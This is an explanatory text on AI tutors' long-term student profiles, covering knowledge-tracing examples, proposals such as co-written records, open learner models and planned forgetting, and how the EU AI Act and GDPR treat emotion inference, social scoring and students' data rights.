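Suppose the probabilities of guessing, slipping and learning are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the software counts a skill as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95. Hanna starts a new course and answers every question correctly. Her old profile might set her starting estimate at 0.05 or at 0.7. Without a profile, the software starts everyone at 0.3.

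| Starting estimate | After 1 correct answer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.98 | |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.98 | | |

In the first row, for example, *q* is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 0.19, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.27.

Hanna needs four correct answers with the low estimate, three without a profile and two with the high estimate. An unfairly low entry therefore gives her one extra question, and a favourable one saves her one. Over a course with 40 skills, this could add or save 40 questions. Saving that many would be useful but would hardly change her education.

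The profile may also overestimate what Hanna knows. If it puts the probability that she has mastered a skill at 0.7 and she answers the first question wrongly, the estimate falls to 0.30, the starting value without a profile. But if she hasn't mastered the skill, she has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of guessing two answers correctly in a row and skipping work she needs. Without the profile, she would have to guess three correctly, and her chance would be 0.8%.

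The software corrects its estimates only if it keeps asking questions. If a teacher puts Hanna in a lower set because of the 0.05 estimate, Hanna may never see the questions that would raise it.

A student's profile is also reliable only if the answers it records are her own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the tutor. A profile based on their practice would have shown growing skill. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did not do clearly worse in the exam than those without AI.

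Fan also points out that dedicated tutoring platforms routinely measure skills, while the general-purpose assistants most students use have no built-in assessment. ChatGPT may store the fact that a student has studied quadratic equations without ever testing whether she can solve one.

### A label that nobody tests

Knowledge tracing works because students who have a skill answer correctly more often than students who don't. An AI tutor may never test a label such as "gives up easily" in a comparable way.

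Suppose Hanna abandons many exercises in the spring because her grandfather needs her. Her tutor infers with a probability of 0.7 that she gives up easily. To spare her frustration, the tutor in her next course offers a hint after 30 seconds. Most people accept a hint when they see one, so suppose that 90% of students who give up easily would take it, and so would 90% of persistent students. The same kind of calculation as before then gives:

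(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7

The tutor's estimate of how likely the label is to fit Hanna stays the same however many hints she accepts. If the developer wrongly assumed that persistent students refuse hints, the estimate would rise as she accepted them. To test the label, the tutor would sometimes have to withhold a hint and see whether Hanna carries on.

ECNUClaw's rule for low self-efficacy carries a similar risk, because easier work gives a pupil fewer chances to show that she can handle harder work. She can still raise her score by writing "got it", but the increase reflects only her choice of words.

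The best argument for carrying such traits forward comes from Liu and colleagues, who suggest that a tutor may need many conversations to notice them. In their small experiment, one AI model acted out 35 tutoring conversations with invented students, and a second tried to infer each student's characteristics from the text. The second model identified the student's misconception in 91.4% of cases and anxiety in all of them, but got conscientiousness right in only 68.6%. They conclude that a profile should preserve traits that take long to surface. But the result is also a reason for caution, because about a third of the conscientiousness entries would have been wrong, and a tutor that relies on an old entry may not collect the evidence to correct it.

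A second experiment shows that even a true profile entry can mislead an AI model. The researchers removed one fact at a time from a student's profile and measured how much the model's choice of teaching strategies changed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Removing her favourite hobby changed it by 0.273, more than removing her self-efficacy (0.207) or her ability to sustain effort (0.080).

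In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues reviewed 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. They warn that a summary written months ago can override new evidence simply because the software retrieves the summary more readily.

### Azimi's proposal for a co-written record

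In *Who Designs the Designer?*, Azimi (2026) proposes that students write the record together with the software, and that one record follow a student through her whole education. The teacher would set the goals and a standard route through the material, and the student would help decide how the software adapts that route to her.

Either the student or the software can start an entry. The student may name a pattern she suspects, such as drafting better by hand. The software then suggests a way to test this, and she accepts, changes or rejects it. The software may also point out something in work she has submitted and ask whether it is a concern. It is not allowed to infer her state of mind from traces she can't see, such as typing speed or pauses.

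A pattern becomes a rule only after the student and the software explicitly adopt it, and the record keeps the conversation that led to the rule. This would preserve much of the context that ECNUClaw's profile loses. The student can read and revise the record at any time, or revoke it entirely. About once a year, she and the software review it and remove what no longer helps.

Azimi argues that the software may record that a student writes better after a break but must not draw psychological conclusions from this, because a student can't meaningfully consent to psychological labels from an institution with power over her academic future. This rule would exclude "gives up easily" but might still allow "stops after two failed attempts", and a teacher who read that could easily draw the forbidden conclusion herself.

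Azimi recognises that the institution holding the record also grades the student, so the proposal requires that students can withdraw without any academic consequence. Azimi argues that individual universities can't guarantee this without outside rules.

One of Azimi's examples shows how hard the guarantee would be to keep. The software flags a student's essay as having no personal voice and reading as if AI had written it. The student explains that she uses AI for early drafts and edits them in her own voice later. This exchange is useful for her learning, but it also puts an admission on file at a university that can punish her for cheating. If she rejects the software's suggestion, the record still shows that it made one. Azimi opens the paper with Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University whose family spent over $100,000 overturning a false accusation of using AI. A student who had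 heard of that case might choose not to explain how she uses AI.

The university could reduce this problem by barring lecturers and disciplinary staff from the record and letting an outside body hold it. Students would still need to trust this separation, and ordinary school accounts don't provide it, given the administrators' powers over ChatGPT Edu and Gemini.

Azimi argues for going ahead because 95% of students already use AI, so companies are building profiles that students can't contest. That is a good argument for better rules, but a university record might exist alongside the commercial profiles rather than replace them. Azimi hasn't tested the design and lists open questions, including whether co-writing gives students real influence or only the feeling of it. Students who write confidently about their own learning would probably benefit most, so Azimi wants courses to teach this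 skill.

### Open learner models

An open learner model is an older and more modest idea. The software shows the student what its model of her contains, often as a bar for each skill. Some versions only let her view the entries, some let her edit them, and others let her challenge an entry by answering more questions.

Letting a student view her profile does little for her if she is afraid to object to it. Letting her edit it gives her more power, but a teacher may distrust a skill estimate that she raised herself. Letting her challenge an estimate by answering questions works better when she has less power than the university, because she doesn't have to complain or explain anything private. If Hanna thinks her algebra estimate of 0.05 is wrong, she can correct it with four right answers, and the university learns only that she can do the algebra.

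This advantage applies only to entries that questions can test. Hanna could hardly disprove "gives up easily" by answering questions, and to explain the abandoned exercises she would have to mention her grandfather. A school that uses an open learner model could therefore leave out any entry it can't offer the student a test for.

### Expiry dates, fresh starts and student-held records

Planned forgetting removes or weakens entries as they age. If an entry's weight halved every term, a note about Hanna's frustration in spring would have an eighth of its original weight three terms later. Because nobody has to ask for this, a student who is too timid to object, or who doesn't know about the entry, gets the same protection as a confident one.

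Deleting an old entry protects a student more than merely not using it. Liu and colleagues propose "adaptive forgetting", which drops outdated details from the version that tutors read but keeps the full profile in storage for research. This would make an old label less likely to affect a student's lessons, but it would not protect her from a breach or a new use of the stored profile. The institution also sets the expiry date and can change it while the data still exists.

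A fresh start goes further and gives every course an empty profile. This also protects students without requiring them to refuse anything. In the earlier example, Hanna would have to answer one more question per skill than she would with a favourable profile. A student whose needs take time to discover would lose more. Azimi argues that useful patterns emerge over months, so a system that begins again with each ten-week course would never build a thorough profile of its students. A school should keep arrangements such as extra exam time outside the tutor's memory, so that the reset doesn't erase them.

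With a student-held record, the student keeps the profile and decides which tutors may read it. Liu and colleagues leave open who should own their portable profile. A student who holds the file can refuse access to a company or a new school that has no claim to it. She has less control when a lecturer who will mark her work asks to see it. If most of the class agree, a refusal may look like a sign that something is wrong. The arrangement would therefore need a rule that stops teachers from asking, or at least from finding out who declined.

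Schools can combine these approaches, using different ones for different types of entry. Skill estimates could move to the next course, where the tutor would check them with a few questions. Labels about mood or character could expire at the end of each course unless the student chose to keep them. Hanna's new tutor would then have a rough estimate of which algebra she can do, but no record of the exercises she abandoned in the spring.

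## What European Union law forbids and leaves open

Schools can usually choose whether to delete old labels or keep moods out of student profiles, but two European Union (EU) laws limit that choice. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a few uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whether or not it uses AI.

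Suppose that Hanna goes to school in an EU country and her profile there has six entries. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in education applies to only some of them:

| Entry | Source | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Frustrated" | Her face on camera | Prohibited |
| "Anxious" | Her tone of voice | Prohibited |
| "Looked away 14 times" | Eye tracker | Allowed, but "inattentive" would be prohibited |
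| "Lacks confidence" | Her messages to an AI tutor | Probably allowed |
| D in mathematics | Her teacher | Allowed |
| 30% risk of dropping out | Grades and attendance | Allowed |

"Allowed" here means only that this one ban doesn't apply. A system that the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

### The ban on inferring emotions

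Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in an educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers banned this because they doubted the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because they thought students and employees had too little power to refuse.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly. It covers public and private institutions at every level, online teaching, and admissions tests. It also covers software that infers students' interest and attention, so calling a label "engagement" instead of "emotion" doesn't avoid the ban. A student may choose to use a language app that reads her face at home, but her school can't require it. The "emotional feedback via webcam"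 that an Alpha-affiliated school described in its application would be illegal in the EU.

The Commission doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and it doesn't count detecting a visible gesture as emotion recognition. Software may record that a student is smiling but not conclude that she is happy. The Hangzhou school's penalty for lying on the desk, which it kept, would therefore probably fall outside the ban, but its earlier scores for sad and angry faces would not. Counting raised heads in a lecture hall would probably fall outside the ban too, as long as the software didn't assign a state of mind to any particular student.

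These guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### Why the same label can be legal or illegal

The Commission reads the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, although the ban's wording doesn't mention such data. It takes this condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data include faces, voices, eye movements, heartbeats and the way a person types, but not the content of what the person writes.

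The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is software that judges the tone of an article. A child's messages to a tutor are more personal, but the same reasoning seems to cover them. ECNUClaw could then keep lowering a pupil's self-efficacy score whenever she types "can't". The detectors that Nasiar and colleagues tested, which use errors and requests for hints, would probably be legal too, but they could become illegal if a developer added students' typing rhythm to improve them.

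The legality of a label therefore depends on the signal it was inferred from. "Frustrated" is prohibited if it comes from Hanna's face and probably allowed if it comes from her sentences, although either inference could be wrong and a teacher would read both labels in the same way. The distinction can be defended because students have more control over what they type than over their facial expressions. However, Hanna has to type to use an AI tutor, and she may not know that it is also inferring her mood. The Court could also reject the Commission's interpretation, since the ban itself refers to AI systems that infer emotions without specifying what data they use.

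Gaze tracking is harder to classify. The European Commission would let a university track students' eyes during an online exam to detect unauthorised material, but not to detect anxiety. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, argues for a stricter reading in which a flag such as "likely intent to glance off-screen" is a prohibited inference about intention. The commentary wrongly places the word "intentions" in the ban itself rather than in the definition, but its argument still has some force because the Commission accepts that the ban covers intentions. Proctoring software is useful mainly because it suggests that a student who "looked left for nine seconds" is "trying to cheat", which is an inference about the student's state of mind.

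In ordinary lessons, a school could keep the gaze record and let a teacher interpret it. The software would then infer nothing, but a teacher who sees that Hanna looked away 14 times may well decide that she wasn't paying attention.

### Medical and safety exceptions

A school can't avoid the ban just by describing its software as a wellbeing tool. The Commission wants both exceptions read narrowly, and limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. Software that helps an autistic student understand other people's expressions may qualify, but software that screens a whole school for depression or burnout doesn't, nor does software that measures motivation or satisfaction with lessons. A European school that copied the emotional screening of 800 pupils in Wuhan would probably break the law if the machine relied on faces or voices.

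Safety means protecting life and health and does not include preventing theft. The Commission allows an employer to measure loss of concentration where people work with dangerous machines or chemicals, and a vocational school could presumably argue that its workshop qualifies too. The school would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and limit who is monitored and for how long. It also couldn't use the data for anything else, such as an attention score in the student's profile.

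Actors and trainee teachers may practise with emotion recognition in role play if the results can't affect their marks or certificates.

### Whether a student profile can be a social score

The AI Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring. The ban sounds as if it might cover any long-term student profile, but three conditions narrow it:

1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
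2. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment.
3. That treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

Hanna's profile easily meets the first condition. A "score" can be a number, a ranking or a label, and the European Commission accepts that it can be based on data from surveillance or inferences. If the school moves her to a lower set because of the profile, that probably meets the second condition. The Commission doesn't require the score to be the only cause, so having a teacher approve each decision doesn't exempt the school from the ban if the score plays an important part in the decision.

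The third condition will usually protect the school, because marks, attendance and the choice of a mathematics set are all part of schooling. Placement in a lower set also isn't an extreme response to a D. Hanna could argue that the placement was unjustified because the profile misrepresented her, and the school and supplier would have to show an inspector that the data were relevant and the system worked as intended. But a court might well treat a poor placement as an ordinary mistake.

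The prohibition may apply if the data come from outside students' studies. Suppose a European university combined logs of gym visits and lunch purchases with students' social media activity into a score, and used it to refuse scholarships. This would resemble one of the Commission's examples of a prohibited system, in which an authority looks for fraud in student housing grants using applicants' internet connections and family status. Harsh treatment alone can also be enough for a system to be prohibited. In another of the Commission's examples, a city withdraws benefits from residents for faults such as returning library books late. A school that expelled a pupil over years of late homework would be doing something similar.

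This condition is close to Nissenbaum's theory because both depend on whether information has left the setting that gave it meaning. But lawyers will have to decide how large a "context" is. If the whole school counts as one, a remark Hanna made to her tutor in confidence and a decision about her set fall within the same context. Nissenbaum would treat the remark as a separate flow with its own norms.

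Pasco County's list would raise a further problem because it was meant to predict crime. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Commission's examples include a police system that raises a child's risk level because of a sibling or friend, much as the Florida manual counted "delinquent friends". Both bans apply only to AI systems. The Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a list based on fixed thresholds for grades and absences might not be covered. The GDPR and the EU's separate data protection rules for police would still apply.

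### High-risk uses in education

For many other uses, the AI Act permits the system but attaches duties to it. Annex III of the Act lists these "high-risk" uses. In education, they are systems that:

- decide on admission or assign students to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assess what level of education a person should receive or can access;
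- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

An AI tutor that scores Hanna's algebra and then chooses her next exercises seems to fit the second description. The dropout score fits less clearly, because the list doesn't mention dropout prediction. The list would probably cover it if the school used it to choose her set or course. If a counsellor only used it to decide whom to call first, as in Wisconsin, the school would have a better argument that it falls outside the list.

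A supplier can normally claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that systems used for profiling don't qualify for this exemption. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says that having a teacher check the output doesn't change a system's classification.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, document how each system works and keep monitoring it after sale. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they must also register it in a public EU database. A school must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell students when it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the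 system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Students affected by a significant decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties address several problems in the earlier cases. Niulanshan would have had to inform its pupils, and a parent could have looked up the supplier in a register. But a supplier can meet all these duties and still sell a system that turns three months of family illness into a risk score, because the school can't learn why Hanna's homework was late from even good documentation of the training data.

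The amended Act also makes it easier to find out whether a system is biased. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets schools and other users of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards. Previously, only suppliers had this permission. A school could now check whether a score is less accurate for disabled students, although the groups in a single school would often be too small for a reliable answer.

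### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment that postponed them by 16 months. Lawmakers explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, reports Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The main dates are now:

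| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on emotion inference and social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in education |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last two rows leave a gap. If a supplier puts a system on the market before December 2027, the duties don't apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The supplier can sell more copies of the same model after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed, which should cover most state schools. A private school could use an old, unchanged system for longer. If Hanna is fifteen in December 2026, she will probably have left school before her state school's existing software has to comply.

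The Commission was supposed to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. Paul Weiss was still waiting for the final text when the amendment appeared in late July. A school that relies on the draft when buying a dropout predictor takes some risk, because the Commission can still change the draft's examples and the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

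### Consent and purpose under the GDPR

The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies to all six entries in Hanna's profile. The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR, but in separate legislation.

A school needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one option, but it must be freely given. According to the GDPR's introductory text, this is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance of power. Azimi bases the demand for penalty-free withdrawal on this passage. A consent form signed at the start of term is therefore weak protection for a school that films its pupils.

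Students don't automatically gain from this. A state school can often rely instead on its public task of providing education, which doesn't require consent. Hanna then has no right to refuse in advance, but she can object because of her particular situation, and the school must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. It could easily show such reasons for keeping her marks. It would find that much harder for a record of her eye movements, because the GDPR also requires an organisation to collect no more data than it needs.

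Purpose limitation fills the gap that Nissenbaum found in her own theory, which had no parameter for use. An organisation must state why it collects data and may not later use them for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, it considers the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Using Hanna's homework record to offer her catch-up lessons is close to the original purpose. Trustopia plainly departed from the original purpose when it used learning records from England to sell age checks to gambling companies.

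Purpose limitation is weaker when the school chooses a broad purpose at the start. "Supporting student success" could cover both tutoring and a plan to persuade weak students to leave. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, but a regulator looks at the wording only after a complaint or during an inspection. The law also generally treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards, which lets researchers link school records to later earnings.

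### What Hanna can see and what she can't rewrite

The GDPR gives Hanna a right to a copy of the data about her, including inferred data. The leading case on student records began in 2010, when Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam four times, asked the accountants' institute for his personal data. It sent him some documents but withheld his exam script, saying the script wasn't personal data.

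The Court of Justice disagreed in *Nowak* (2017). It held that a candidate's answers are his personal data because they reveal his knowledge and the way he thinks, and because the institute uses them to judge him. The examiner's comments are also the candidate's personal data, because they record an opinion of his performance. The exam questions are not, so a candidate can't use the right of access to collect them for the next attempt.

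The Irish government and the country's data protection commissioner had objected that candidates could then demand to "correct" their answers. The Court replied that accuracy depends on a record's purpose. An exam script should show what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer shows this accurately. The candidate could demand a correction if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of his pages, or recorded comments that didn't reflect the examiner's judgement. He could also ask for the script to be destroyed once the institute no longer needed it.

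By the same reasoning, Hanna can read her D and the marking behind it, but her grandfather's illness doesn't entitle her to have it changed to a B, because the D accurately records her work that term. If the record is incomplete, she can ask the school to add a short statement to complete it. American law allows a similar statement only from parents who have lost a hearing.

The dropout score is hard to correct for a different reason. European data protection regulators give the example of a patient whom a computer places in a group with a high risk of heart disease. If she never falls ill, the entry isn't necessarily wrong, because it only described a probability. Likewise, if Hanna finished school with excellent marks, that wouldn't prove "30% risk" was inaccurate. She would do better to check the data behind the score, which might include an authorised absence that the school had recorded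 as truancy. She could challenge "Lacks confidence" more directly, because it is a claim about her rather than a group, but she would still have to persuade the school that it was wrong.

Hanna's right to erasure is also limited. She can ask the school to delete data it no longer needs, but not data it must keep by law or still needs for its public task. The right therefore helps her more with old chat logs than with final grades.

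The right to data portability lets people take a machine-readable copy of their data to another service. It covers data a person has provided, which regulators take to include activity logs, but not what the organisation has inferred. It also applies only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, so a state school performing its public task doesn't have to give Hanna such a copy. If she has her own account with an AI tutor, she could take her messages to a competitor, but not the inference that she "lacks confidence". This may suit her, since the new tutor would start without that label. It is a problem for those who want learner models to move between tutors, because the law doesn't oblige a company to hand over its skill estimates.

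### Decisions made by a score alone

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision, come with safeguards such as a right to human review. Refusing a student a university place would almost certainly be serious enough for this right to apply, while choosing her next algebra exercise would not.

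Having a teacher confirm each result may not be enough for a school to avoid this rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that estimates whether people will repay loans. It held that the company's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders formally made the decision. If a ministry calculated dropout scores and schools routinely used them to assign pupils to courses, the ministry's calculation could fall under the rule. Hanna's case would be borderline, because her teacher, whose first impression of her came from an amber mark, could disagree with the mark but had little reason to.

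### Enforcement so far

The clearest precedents concern cameras, and they come from data protection law:

- In 2019, the Swedish regulator fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for using facial recognition to take attendance. The trial had lasted three weeks and involved 22 students. The board said they had consented, but the regulator replied that students depend on their school too much for that consent to be valid.
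- In 2020, a court in Marseille stopped a plan for facial recognition at the gates of two French high schools, again partly because pupils could not freely consent.
- In 2021, the Italian regulator fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over software that filmed students during remote exams and flagged unusual behaviour.

Regulators have also dealt with ordinary school software. In 2024, the Danish authority told 53 municipalities that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of its own purposes, such as developing its products. In 2025, the Austrian authority found that Microsoft had unlawfully tracked a pupil who used its education software and had not properly answered a request for her data. These cases affect far more pupils than a three-week trial, but they took years, and most schools kept using the products in the meantime.

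Enforcement of the AI Act has had less time to develop. Fines for breaking its bans became possible only in August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, and can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU gave as one reason for the 2026 delay that countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Each country also decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a state school may face only an order to stop.

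### Too weak or too strict

Critics who find the rules too weak often object that the emotion ban is too narrow. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on emotion inference almost everywhere, with exceptions mainly for health and research. The law that followed does not ban it in most settings outside work and education, such as when a child uses an AI tutor at home without her school's involvement. The exemption for text may matter more in the long run, since AI tutors learn about students mostly from what they write.

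The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR gives people much less control over conclusions drawn about them than over the data they supply. They propose that an organisation should have to justify a risky inference before using it, by showing that the data are relevant and the method is reliable. Under such a rule, Hanna's school would have to explain why a few typed sentences support "lacks confidence", instead of waiting for a fifteen-year-old to dispute it. Azimi wants the EU to go further and arrange independent certification of educational systems that adapt to students' behaviour.

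The opposite complaint is that the law blocks useful help. A pupil who is too shy to raise her hand might benefit if software detected her confusion, and a school that can't screen for depression may overlook someone who needs a doctor. The Commission accepts that emotion recognition can be useful in medicine and safety. But the exceptions are narrow, so a school can't try a promising system on ordinary classes merely because it might help.

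Current detectors are often wrong about new students, so this drawback seems small. If they became much more accurate, the objection would be stronger, though students like those in Han's experiment might still dislike being watched. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans regularly, so lawmakers can reconsider if better evidence appears.

The ban also doesn't stop a school from looking for confused pupils in other ways. A teacher may judge from a pupil's face whether she is confused, and software may offer a hint after three wrong answers or ask a pupil whether she is stuck. These methods miss pupils who guess correctly or who say they are fine when they aren't. The data protection rules don't forbid agencies from sharing information when a child is in danger, but staff who are unsure of the law may hesitate.
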